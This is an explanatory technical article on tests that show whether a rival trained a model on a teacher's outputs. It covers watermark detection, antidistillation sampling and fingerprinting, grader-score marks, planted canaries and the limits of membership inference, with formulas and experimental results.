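According to *Watermark Basins*, the basin test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a rival could escape detection only by giving up what it wanted from the teacher. The results support this only in part. The smallest students, with 135 million parameters, solved under 2% of GSM8K's school-level problems, and the test caught at most 10% of them at the 0.1% rate. But students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87–89% of the problems, and the test caught only 24% of them with a three-token window. With a one-token window, it caught 56% of the Llama-Guard-3-1B students, even though they solved under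 4%.

Token counting also did much better than the basin test on one architecture. For Gemma-2-2B with a one-token window, it detected 88% of students, compared with 7% for the basin test. A verifier could run both tests on the same answers, as long as it corrected for the added chance of a false positive.

Token counting can also do better than the 29% figure. Giving more weight to tokens where the teacher had been uncertain, as the TextSeal detector does, raised the share caught on the default student, Qwen2.5-3B, from 28% to 60% with a one-token window and from 6% to 40% with a two-token window. With a three-token window, the share stayed at 2%, while the basin test caught 84%. The basin test's advantage is therefore most secure for longer windows.

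The next table shows the results when the researchers changed the teacher, watermark or temperature. All are for Qwen2.5-3B students, with a three-token window and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Setting | Basin test (%) | Token counting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: DeepSeek teacher, TextSeal, temperature 1 | 88 | 1 |
| Teacher: gpt-oss-120B | 30 | 2 |
| Teacher: QwQ-32B | 91 | 42 |
| Teacher: Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 64 |
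| Watermark: Gumbel-max | 100 | 0 |
| Watermark: SynthID-Text | 78 | 4 |
| Watermark: green list | 34 | 2 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 62 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 22 | 0 |

The basin test also loses power at low temperatures. At temperature 0.5, it still detected 99% of students with a one-token window but missed most of them with a three-token window. Its arrows for the keys came from text sampled at temperature 1, so the mismatch may explain some of the loss. A verifier could prepare arrows at several temperatures, but would again have to allow for the extra attempts.

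The SynthID-Text result is encouraging for Google and Anthropic, which use versions of that scheme. The gpt-oss-120B result is less encouraging, because the test missed 70% of that model's students even though they had clearly learned from it, gaining 29 percentage points on GSM8K.

### The verifier has to ask about the right subject

The verifier has to guess what the rival wanted from the teacher. To see how much this guess matters, the researchers tested 100 students distilled on one mathematics collection, OpenR1-Math, using prompts from five sources and rebuilding both tests for each source. These are the percentages of students caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

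| Source of the prompts | Basin test, 1-token window | Basin test, 3-token window | Token counting, 1-token window | Token counting, 3-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100 | 83 | 49 | 12 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74 | 38 | 49 | 7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 14 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Code | 5 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| General chat | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The basin test lost most of its power when the verifier switched from math problems like those in the training data to simpler ones. On code and chat, it did little better than chance. A negative result on one subject therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the suspect trained on the teacher's answers in another. On code, token counting with a one-token window worked better than the basin test, perhaps because some short phrases occur in both code and mathematics.

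Detection also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. In the main experiment, the verifier gave the suspect the same system prompt that the rival had used in training, which an outside verifier usually wouldn't know. With that prompt, the basin test caught 88% of students in the default setting. It caught 45% at the 0.1% rate with a three-token window when the verifier used a neutral system prompt and new problems from OpenR1-Math.

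### Why token counting did better in 2024

Token counting looked much stronger in the 2024 study. With text marked by single-key Gumbel-max and a one-token window, the average p-value was about 10^−47 after 30,000 tokens. In the 2026 study, with the same type of watermark and window, token counting detected only 28% of students at a 0.1% false-positive rate, even with about a million tokens. Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez, who led the 2024 study, also worked on the later one, so unfamiliarity with the older test probably doesn't explain the weaker result.

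The main set-ups of the two studies differ in several ways:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Green list, two-token window | TextSeal, windows of one to three tokens |
| Training text | 100,000 short instructions and answers | 1,900 long mathematics traces |
| Amount of text | About 14 million tokens | Perhaps 5 million tokens |
| Training method | All weights, three epochs | Adapter, three epochs |
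| Learning rate | 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−5 |
| Students per setting | 1 | 50 or 100 |

(The estimate of 5 million tokens is based on the TextSeal experiment, in which Sander and colleagues counted 15.1 million characters in 1,991 traces from the same teacher.)

The amount of text probably matters more than the type of watermark. The type can't be the main reason for the two studies' very different results, since both tested Gumbel-max. When there are about a third as many tokens, each window appears less often in the student's training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the key makes more likely after it.

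The kind of text is another likely cause, because many tokens in a calculation have only one correct value. The 2024 students learned from general instructions or encyclopedia articles, which give a writer more choice. The results by teacher also suggest that the text matters. Token counting caught 64% of Llama-3.1-8B's students, even with a three-token window. The researchers trained the students of all three alternative teachers for eight epochs instead of three, which may have made them easier to catch, but token counting caught only 2% of gpt-oss-120B's students.

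Training through an adapter may also have weakened the mark, as it did when Sander and colleagues tried it in 2024. An adapter's size depends on its rank, and the 2026 experiments used a large rank, 512. In a separate series with a three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, the basin test detected every student at rank 512 but only 16% at rank 16. A rival that used a small adapter to save memory would therefore be much harder to catch than the main results suggest. The results are also for the case where every training trace carries the mark, and the basin test does no better than chance when 10% or fewer do.

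The two studies also measured success differently. The 2024 p-values come from one student per setting, so they can't be compared directly with a share of students caught. No one has varied these conditions one at a time in an experiment, so we don't know how much each contributed.

### Other black-box tests

Adapters don't always hide a watermark from black-box tests. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite whole datasets with the SynthID-Text watermark, then trained students on them through adapters at learning rates 2.5 to 5 times higher than the one in *Watermark Basins*. They asked the students the questions in the dataset and scored only the 40% of tokens where another model was most uncertain about what came next. For one student trained on medical questions, the test gave a p-value of 2 × 10^−172.

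That verifier had a large advantage, because it held the marked data and could repeat the training questions. The result shows what token counting can do in a supervised test, while *Watermark Basins* studies the harder unsupervised case. The p-values also look unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of dataset and model in which the model had not been trained on marked data, none gave a false alarm at the 5% level, but five gave p-values that round to 1.00. If the formula were right, a p-value that high would occur about once in 200 tests.

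Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, a separate group, reran both token tests while developing a rival method in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026). They marked sets of 1,000 exam questions and trained four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on them, again through adapters. At a 5% false-positive rate, the 2024 test detected the mark in 10 of 60 students, where chance would give about three. The test from *Leave No TRACE* detected it in 36. The mark from the 2024 method was often present even when the black-box test missed it. For Llama-3-8B trained on one set of questions, reading mode gave a median p-value of 8 × 10^−9, while the black-box test gave 0.36. These results support the finding that token counting is weak when there is little marked text, but they don't check the basin test itself.

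Huang and colleagues secretly chose 250 pairs of common words and had GPT-5 edit the exam questions so that the two words in each pair appeared together more often. They then asked each student to write 20,000 questions and checked whether the words in the secret pairs appeared together more often than those in other pairs. This caught 58 of the 60 students. The method doesn't use watermark windows, and because a pair can appear anywhere in a question, the student doesn't have to repeat an exact phrase.

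The comparison isn't entirely even, because GPT-5 made the edits for the word-pair method while a much smaller model rewrote the questions for the other tests. The word-pair method is also designed for a dataset that its owner can edit before publishing. A company selling access to a model would have to edit each answer before sending it, which would add cost and delay.

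## Can outputs be altered so that a student learns the mark, or learns badly?

The watermarks described so far favour certain tokens whether or not a student is likely to learn from them. A teacher's owner can instead estimate how each token would change a student that trained on it, and choose tokens accordingly. The owner might do this so that training on the teacher's answers brings little benefit, or so that the student absorbs a watermark more strongly and a later test can identify the student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) treats these as separate but complementary goals, though only the second produces evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's text.

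### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried to produce reasoning traces that people could still read but that rivals would not benefit from using to train a student model. The threat of distillation gives companies a reason to shorten or hide their models' traces, but doing so makes the models less useful to honest customers.

The owner doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, in place of the rival's. It picks a task to protect, such as school mathematics, and measures the proxy's loss on it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the proxy gives to good solutions, so a higher loss means the proxy is worse at the task.

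Suppose the teacher is about to write a token and *x* is one of the candidates. If the proxy trained on *x* for one small step, its weights θ would move to θ + η∇log p(x). Here p(x) is the proxy's probability for *x*, the gradient ∇log p(x) is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and η is the size of the step. The loss ℓ would change by

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x)) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(x) is positive, learning *x* makes the proxy worse at the protected task. Antidistillation sampling makes such tokens likelier by giving each candidate the score

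log P(x) / τ + λΔ(x)

where P(x) is the teacher's own probability for *x*, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the effect. The software then applies the softmax formula and draws a token as usual. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling.

Computing Δ directly would take a training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a piece of calculus. For a very small step, the change in loss is proportional to the dot product of two gradients:

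Δ(x) / η ≈ ∇ℓ · ∇log p(x)

A dot product is the same in either order. The effect on the loss of a step towards *x* therefore equals the effect on log p(x) of a step in the direction that raises the loss, and the second quantity is much cheaper to compute. The owner calculates ∇ℓ once and saves two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly in the direction that raises the loss and one moved the opposite way. The estimate for each token is then

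[log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ − ε∇ℓ)] / 2ε

where ε is a small number, 0.01 in the experiments. One run of each copy gives the answer for the whole vocabulary at once.

In effect, the method favours tokens to which a slightly worse version of the proxy gives a higher probability than a slightly better version does. If the worse version gives a token a 3% probability and the better version gives it 2%, the estimate is ln(1.5)/0.02, or about 20. With λ at 0.0025, this adds 0.05 to the token's score, which raises its weight in the softmax by about 5%.

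The proxy in the experiments was about half the teacher's size, so running the two copies roughly doubled the computation needed to write an answer. A smaller proxy would reduce the extra computation.

### What the teacher loses and what the student loses

The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. The student came from a different family, so the researchers could check whether tokens chosen to harm one model also harm another. For comparison, they raised the teacher's temperature, which also makes its answers worse.

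On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost one point did not lower the student's accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a student trained on the teacher's ordinary outputs scored 52%. When the researchers accepted a four-point loss in the teacher's accuracy, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to as little as 40%.

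The method also worked on the competition problems in MATH, but apparently less well. Slides from a talk by Savani and colleagues report that when the teacher lost five points of accuracy, students lost roughly 10, 20 and 3 points on the three benchmarks. The 3-point loss is probably for MATH, since the slides describe MATH as a hard task studied at academic scale.

The rival's student lost nine points while the teacher lost one, but the student would still have been better off than with no distillation. To push the student below its starting level on GSM8K, the owner had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to about 70%. With temperature alone, it had to fall to 20%. Few companies would give up 20 points of their model's accuracy on school arithmetic to stop a competitor from learning from it.

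The damage comes from the choice of tokens and not just from added noise. When Savani and colleagues randomly shuffled the adjustments among the tokens and flipped their signs, the student's accuracy fell less for the same drop in the teacher's. With the original adjustments, the student's loss fell on the training traces and rose on held-out problems, so it was learning the altered traces well and becoming worse at mathematics as a result.

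Accuracy figures also understate how much worse the traces become for a person reading them. At a setting that left the teacher with 82% accuracy, one sample trace contained a solution to a problem about saving for a wallet, followed for no reason by the nickname "Stingy Betty" for the girl in the problem. At 71%, another trace reached a correct solution only after repeating the word "fiber" and including a statement that its main role was to handle a type of web request. At 28%, much of the text was gibberish in a mixture of English and Chinese.

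*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of damage, including traces that switch language in reply to an English question but still reach the right answer. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also found that making traces harder to learn from often lowers accuracy and makes the language less natural. A rival that notices the damage can stop collecting the traces, so *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) argues that a practical defence has to be hard to detect and work on students the owner knows nothing about.

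All these experiments used students that trained on whatever the teacher produced. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that students that adapt to such defences recover substantially more capability on GSM8K and MATH than tests with passive students suggest. The student losses above therefore better describe a rival that does not try to get around the defence. In a talk about *Antidistillation Sampling* published by the research organisation FAR.AI, co-author Zico Kolter called the method "not a practical approach yet by any means".

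Even if the method worked perfectly, a damaged student would not be evidence of who trained it or on what. A model can be bad at mathematics because it is too small, or because its developer used poor data or the wrong learning rate. The damage isn't tied to a secret key, so the owner can't calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on its outputs would show it. If the damage is severe, the rival will probably discard the student, leaving the owner nothing to test.

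### Turning the method into a watermark

The derivation works for any quantity the owner wants to raise in the student, not only the loss on mathematics problems. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, instead uses the probability that the student picks a green token. It keeps the green lists and the method of counting green tokens, but instead of adding the same bonus to every green token, it gives a larger boost to those that would do most to make a student pick green tokens in future.

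Let q_t be the proxy's probability for token *t*, and L its total probability for all the green tokens at this point in the text. The owner wants to know how much L would rise if the proxy trained on *t*. The two-copy shortcut is no longer practical because the green list changes with the watermark window, so the owner would have to recompute the direction that raises L for every token the teacher writes. Xu and colleagues instead derive an approximate formula for the rise in L.

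1. They first calculate how L responds to each of the proxy's scores. By the rules for differentiating the softmax formula, a small increase in the score of token *t* changes L by r_t = q_t × (1[t is green] − L) per unit, where 1[t is green] is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Raising a green token's score adds to L but takes some probability from the other green tokens, and the "− L" accounts for this.
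2. A training step on *t* tries to raise the score of *t* and lower every token's score in proportion to its probability.
3. The scores all depend on the same weights, so changing one score can disturb others. Xu and colleagues assume that these side effects are negligible and that training can move every score equally easily. This holds exactly if the student trains only its final layer, and is an approximation otherwise.
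4. Under this assumption, the rise in L from training on *t* is proportional to r_t minus the average of r over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The average is the same whichever token the teacher writes, so it cancels in the softmax formula.

This leaves the adjustment

Δ_t = q_t × (1[t is green] − L)

The software multiplies this value by a strength λ and adds the result to the teacher's score for *t*. The method needs one run of the proxy per token and no gradients, so it takes less computation than antidistillation sampling.

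This example reuses the sentence "The weather today was cold and", with a vocabulary of only four words. "Grey" and "sugary" are green, and the teacher and the proxy give the same probabilities. The proxy's total green probability is L = 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. The adjustment is 0.40 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.232 for "grey" and 0.50 × (0 − 0.42) = −0.21 for "overcast". The table's last two columns give each word's probability after fingerprinting with λ = 4 and after a plain green-list bonus of 1.61, which produces the same total green probability.

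| Word | List | Original probability | Adjustment Δ | With fingerprinting | With a plain green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | red | 50% | −0.210 | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| grey | green | 40% | +0.232 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| damp | red | 8% | −0.034 | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| sugary | green | 2% | +0.012 | 1.6% | 3.7% |

Both methods raise the share of green words from 42% to 78%. But the plain bonus nearly doubles the chance of the absurd word "sugary", while fingerprinting slightly lowers it. The factor q_t keeps the adjustment close to zero for words to which the proxy gives low probability. Such words make the text worse and are less useful for teaching the student to prefer green words.

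The formula also does less damage than a plain bonus where only one token is right. Suppose the correct next token in a calculation is red and has a probability of 99%, while a wrong token is green and has 1%. At the strengths Xu and colleagues used in one of their comparisons, a plain bonus of 6 would raise the wrong token's probability to about 80%, and fingerprinting with λ = 140 would raise it to about 14%. Even at 14%, a chain of reasoning with many such steps would often go wrong.

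### Trials on mathematics, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues tested fingerprinting on the GSM8K problems, conversations from the public collection OASST1, and short programming tasks from MBPP. For the first two, they used the same teacher and proxy as in the antidistillation sampling experiments. For code, they used versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in programming. Some students were the same model as the proxy, and others came from the Llama family. The watermark had a two-token window and put half of the vocabulary on the green list.

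They trained the students on the marked answers, mostly through adapters, and measured how often the students favoured green tokens in new text from the teacher. On GSM8K, at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was about 0.01 for fingerprinting and 0.09 for a plain green list. Both values come from Hoeffding's inequality, which tends to give p-values that are too large. Fingerprinting also left a stronger mark in dialogue for the same loss of fluency, and in code for the same share of programs that ran correctly.

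The advantage shrank when the verifier had the student's actual training data. The two methods then did about equally well on code, and also on mathematics when the proxy and the student were different models. Choosing tokens carefully thus helps most in the unsupervised case. Xu and colleagues made that case fairly easy for the verifier, though, because it reused the student's training prompts and only generated new answers to them.

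The test for models with closed weights works only if the suspect model's interface lets a customer write the start of the model's answer. The tester supplies the beginning of one of the teacher's answers, samples the suspect's next token, and repeats this at many positions.

Strengthening the mark makes the teacher less accurate. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues strengthened both methods until the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 52% with fingerprinting and 47% with a plain green list. Savani and colleagues found that the same teacher scored about 90% without any mark, but they allowed longer answers and used other GSM8K problems. The exact loss is therefore uncertain, but it is probably more than 30 points.

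Even so, the evidence was modest. The next table gives typical p-values from the open-weight test, based on ten students for each training method.

| How the rival trained the student | Fingerprinting | Plain green list |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 1 epoch | 0.018 | 0.32 |
| Adapter, 4-bit compressed base model, 1 epoch | 0.034 | 0.47 |
| All weights, 1 epoch | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| All weights, 3 epochs | 0.0004 | 0.35 |

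These figures are much weaker evidence than the p-values below 10^−30 that Sander and colleagues obtained in 2024 with a plain green list and a much smaller bonus. The amount of training explains part of the gap. The GSM8K students saw 7,473 answers of at most 512 tokens each, less than 4 million tokens in total, and most students went through them once. The 2024 students saw about 14 million tokens three times. The more cautious formula for the p-value also contributes. Xu and colleagues' results therefore show which of two methods works better under the same conditions, but they do little to establish how strong the evidence would be against a rival that collected far more text.

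In a milder setting, the teacher's accuracy was 67% with fingerprinting and 66% with the green list. The researchers trained 100 students on answers marked with each method and another 100 on unmarked answers. In the hardest case, with closed weights, new answers and a proxy unlike the student, fingerprinting detected 55% of the marked students and the green list detected 24%, at a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked ones. The researchers chose the threshold using these same students' results, so it could flag a few models that weren't trained on marked answers in a new sample.

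The sample answers marked by either method are mostly clear when the teacher is about 80% accurate. One plain green-list answer changed the day a babysitter worked from "yesterday" to "last Saturday" but still reached the right result. At stronger settings, both methods produce more mistakes and repetition, though fingerprinted answers are usually more coherent.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a company could mark only its answers to requests that look like an attempt to extract the model. Honest customers would then mostly get normal answers. But the company would have to recognise the suspicious requests in time, and unmarked answers to any it missed would dilute the mark in the student's training data. Fingerprinting still outperformed the green list for most mixtures of marked and unmarked text, but neither method worked when there was too little marked text.

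Xu and colleagues compared fingerprinting only with the green list. In the TextSeal experiments, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text both passed to a student without visibly degrading the traces. Fingerprinting would have to leave a much stronger mark than either of these to justify the lost accuracy, and these trials don't establish that it does.

### Marks carried by scores

In *Radioactive Feedback*, the student learns only from a teacher's grades. The owner hides the mark in small preferences between answers of similar quality, rather than in text.

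The owner first chooses several carriers, which are features of an answer that can take either of two forms. For the smaller students, the carriers were single or double quotation marks in code, "for" or "while" loops, "Therefore" or "So" at the start of the last paragraph, and two ways of writing a conditional in Python. For a larger student, they were problem-solving strategies, such as solving a geometry problem with or without coordinates. A secret code determines which form of each carrier the grader prefers.

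The grader scores each answer from 0 to 100. If an answer deserves at least 60 and clearly falls on one side of its carrier, the grader adds 5 points for the preferred side or subtracts 5 for the other. It leaves all other scores alone. The mark can therefore change the gap between two answers by at most 10 points, so it never reverses the order of answers whose true scores differ by more than 10.

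Such a small adjustment can have a large effect because of how the student trains. The student writes 16 answers to each problem, and the training method rewards each answer according to how many standard deviations its score is from the group's average. Suppose all 16 answers deserve 80 points, but the code raises the half that use double quotation marks to 85 and lowers the rest to 75. The standard deviation is then 5, so every answer is one standard deviation from the average. The only thing the student can learn from this group is to use double quotation marks, and the habit builds up over thousands of problems.

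The researchers compared each marked student with one trained the same way on unmarked scores. Among correct answers where the choice was clear, they measured how much more often the marked student took the preferred side. With a single carrier, the difference ranged from 6 to 65 percentage points. With four carriers at once, it ranged from 7.6 to 15.4 points across nine student-grader pairings, including some with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as graders. The preferences also appeared on six sets of mathematics and programming problems that the student had not trained on.

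The mark did little harm to the student's work. In the nine pairings with four carriers, marked students were 0.4 to 1.1 points more accurate than unmarked ones, while training with the grader had itself raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.7 points. The researchers also varied the size of the adjustment for the larger student:

| Largest adjustment to a score | Shift towards the preferred side | Change in accuracy due to the mark |
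|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.2 points | within 0.1 |
| 2.5 points | 11.5 points | within 0.1 |
| 5 points | 15.4 points | +0.5 |
| 10 points | 17.2 points | −0.35 |

Doubling the adjustment from 5 to 10 therefore gains little. The trade-off is much milder than for fingerprinted text, partly because the grader can choose features that have almost nothing to do with whether an answer is right.

To detect the mark, the verifier needs only the suspect's answers to up to 500 problems per carrier. It adds a point for each correct answer on the preferred side, subtracts one for each correct answer on the other side, and divides by the number of problems. It then ranks the suspect against 100 reference models trained without the mark. Half of these had ordinary scores, and half had scores that favoured unrelated features.

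The researchers ran this test on eight marked students, four in each of two settings. All eight scored higher than every reference model, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. None of 40 unmarked models from other families crossed the threshold. In both settings, the marked students still scored clearly above the reference models with only 400 questions.

The reference models are the weak point of this test. They had the same architecture, training data and training budget as the suspect, which an outside verifier would rarely know. Each set of 100 also took between 16 and 20 million graded answers to train. If the verifier uses the wrong kind of reference model, the p-value may be unreliable, because models differ in their ordinary habits. The code has only four parts, and a model that never trained on marked text but often uses double quotation marks, "for" loops and "Therefore"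 already matches three parts of one possible code. The results for the 40 unmarked models are somewhat reassuring, but each setting included only one other model family.

The habits mostly survived further training on general conversations. After 1,024 more steps, the preference for one closing word had fallen from 43.6 to 39.2 points on GSM8K, and the larger student's problem-solving preferences had barely changed, from 15.4 to 15.2. Training aimed at reversing the preferences cut them to 1.8 points, but the researchers could do this because they knew the code.

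## What can planted canary outputs prove?

A watermark spreads a faint pattern over everything a model writes. A company can instead plant a few distinctive items in its output and look for them in a rival's product, as Google did in December 2010. Its engineers suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying Google's results, because Bing often found the same pages for unusual misspellings. When a user searched for "torsoraphy", Google corrected the spelling to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the Wikipedia article about it first. Bing listed the same article first without correcting the spelling.

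Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes the test. Google made up about 100 search terms that almost nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", for which both engines found nothing or only a few poor matches. For each term, it then forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results. Starting on 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for the terms at home, using Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and the browser's site suggestions switched on, and clicked the planted pages. By 31 December some planted pages had begun to appear on Bing, and Google counted seven to nine matches, depending on when it checked.

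Google made the test public in February 2011. Microsoft replied in *Setting the record straight* (2011), "We do not copy results from any of our competitors. Period. Full stop." Microsoft said that one of Bing's more than a thousand inputs was click data from customers who had agreed to share it, and called Google's test a form of "click fraud".

Microsoft didn't deny that clicks on Google's results could influence Bing. The two companies disagreed about whether learning from those clicks was copying. The planted pages couldn't settle that, or show how much Bing relied on Google overall. Google's Matt Cutts, in *My thoughts on this week's debate*, wrote that he didn't believe Bing was "purely piggybacking". More than 90 of the planted pages never appeared on Bing at all. But a few matches were enough to show that the information came from Google, because an unrelated page at the top of the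 results for a nonsense word has hardly any other explanation.

### Kinds of canary

AI researchers call a planted item of this kind a canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. A canary can take several forms:

- **A random string**, such as a nine-digit number, that a model could hardly produce unless it had seen it.
- **An invented fact.** Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, give the older examples of a fictitious street on a map and a made-up name in a dictionary.
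- **A trigger and its answer**, where a model that has trained on the pair gives the planted answer when someone types the trigger.
- **A reworded document**, in which another model has rewritten the whole text so that its choice of words carries a watermark.

A verifier can look for a canary by prompting the suspect model to produce it, or by checking whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. The second method can detect a canary that the model has partly learned but never outputs.

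### Measuring exposure

The standard measure of how well a model has learned a canary comes from research on privacy. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied whether a model trained on private text might reveal secrets such as credit card numbers. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news articles and trained a small language model on the collection. They then computed the probability the model gave to the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and ranked the numbers from most to least likely.

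The model ranked the planted number first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit. Someone who asked the model to complete the sentence might still have missed the planted number, because the model's most likely first digit was 0.

The researchers call their measure exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

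For a billion candidates, the first term is about 29.9, which is also the exposure of a canary that ranks first, since log₂ 1 is zero. A canary that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 19.9. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, every rank is equally likely and the median exposure is 1.

For a canary drawn at random, exposure converts directly to a p-value. The canary's rank divided by the number of candidates is the chance that a random draw would rank at least as high, and it equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure. An exposure of 10 therefore corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 1,000, and an exposure of 29.9 to about 1 in a billion.

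How often a canary has to appear depends on how much other text there is. Carlini and colleagues put one into a set of 100,000 sentence pairs for training a translation model. After one insertion, the canary was about 1,000 times likelier than chance, which is an exposure of around 10, and after four the model had memorised it completely. When they trained Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, on a billion sequences of words, even 10,000 insertions gave an exposure of only about 10. The single translation canary and the 10,000 email canaries each made up about one in 100,000 training examples. The models were very different, so the close match in exposure may be luck.

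*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same measure for secret codes planted in fine-tuning data. Comparing the true code with alternatives can show that the model gives the true code a slightly higher probability, even if it never writes that code. The comparison requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which a company that keeps its weights closed may not provide.

### Why ordinary membership inference has no known error rate

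Someone who planted nothing can still use membership inference to check whether a text is unusually familiar to the suspect model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the result can't convince a third party such as a judge. A high familiarity score is evidence only if a model that had not trained on the text would rarely get one. To find out how rarely, the accuser would have to train many versions of the suspect model without the text. An outsider can't do this, because they don't know the rest of the training data or the training method and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

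Researchers have tried to avoid retraining by comparing the disputed text with texts that the model can't have seen. One approach uses articles published after the model's training data ends. But newer articles mention later events and may cover different topics, so a model can predict the older article better without having trained on it. Using only articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but the test then covers very little text. The test may also miss the training data, because the developer may have collected articles from that source months before the cut-off.

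Another approach compares a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues use an imaginary example to show how this can go wrong. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with Leo Osborne as likely as Harry Potter. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him. Publishing the books changed the other text on the web, so the rejected name is no longer a fair comparison.

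Membership inference also often flags samples that merely resemble the training data, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. This is a serious problem for evidence of distillation, since two models may give nearly the same answer to the same question. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that the signal also weakens if the developer paraphrases the text before training.

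Getting a model to reproduce a text word for word is stronger evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept it if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt doesn't reveal it. The absence of a match is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text, because models often can't reproduce text they trained on, as Xu and colleagues point out. They also note that models sometimes produce sequences that weren't in their training data.

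### The exact test for a random canary

A random canary removes the need to know how an innocent model would behave. Suppose a news publisher draws a nine-digit identifier at random and hides it in its articles. If a model never trained on the identifier, its ranking of the billion possible numbers has nothing to do with the publisher's draw. The model may have odd habits, such as a strong preference for repeated digits, but only *k* numbers can occupy the top *k* places. The chance that the publisher happened to draw one of them is therefore at most

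*k* / *N*

where *N* is the number of possible canaries. If the publisher accuses only models that rank its identifier in the top 1%, it will wrongly accuse an innocent model at most 1% of the time. This holds whatever the model's size, design or training data. Ranking a real watermark key against decoy keys, as the basin test does, relies on the same argument.

The test requires the publisher to draw the canary at random, with every candidate equally likely. The choice must also not affect anything else the suspect model trained on. A meaningless string meets this second condition better than an interesting fact, because other people may repeat the fact.

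Unlike a novelist, a company that sells access to a model can send the teacher the same prompt again, at the same settings, and get new answers from the same random process. If the customer kept the original answer private, a suspect model that never trained on it should not, on average, assign it a higher probability than the new ones. This gives membership inference a fair comparison, but the 2024 Llama experiments showed that the test can still miss students that trained on only a small share of the logged text.

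### How many repetitions a large model needs

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied random strings planted in the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They added the same string to the end of many documents and trained small models on 100 million tokens in a single pass. They then compared each model's loss on the planted string with its loss on random strings that weren't in its training text.

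Marking more documents strengthened the evidence, but going beyond about 200 helped little because the models already predicted the string so well that the loss could hardly fall further. Longer strings also helped. The loss is an average over the string's characters, so it varies less between long random strings than between short ones, and a given difference in loss is less likely to be due to chance.

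The researchers kept the number of marked documents at 256 and increased the training text to as much as 12 billion tokens. The mark faded in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million. This is encouraging for testing large models, but both models in the experiment were tiny compared with commercial systems.

Wei and colleagues studied a much larger model, BLOOM, without training it. This open model with 176 billion parameters had already trained on web pages that contained cryptographic hashes, which are random-looking strings of letters and digits that computers use to identify files. The researchers treated the hashes as if someone had planted them. Some 128-character hashes stood out by 10 standard deviations after only 12 appearances in 341 billion tokens of training text. Across all the hashes, detection became reliable, at a false-positive rate below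 5%, after about 90 appearances. Two long hashes that appeared many times still gave weak results because most of their copies were in a single document.

CroissantLLM, a smaller model, was much harder to test. It has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. Meeus and colleagues inserted traps into books in its training data. Each trap was a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, usually written by another language model. They repeated each trap up to 1,000 times within one book, and CroissantLLM trained on each book twice.

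With 100 repetitions, the test couldn't detect traps of any length. With 1,000 repetitions of a 100-token trap, it reached an AUC of 0.748, which means it would rank a planted trap as more familiar than one that was never planted about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The more surprising traps were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the most predictable. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books themselves. Few authors would accept that, even with the copies hidden in a web page's code.

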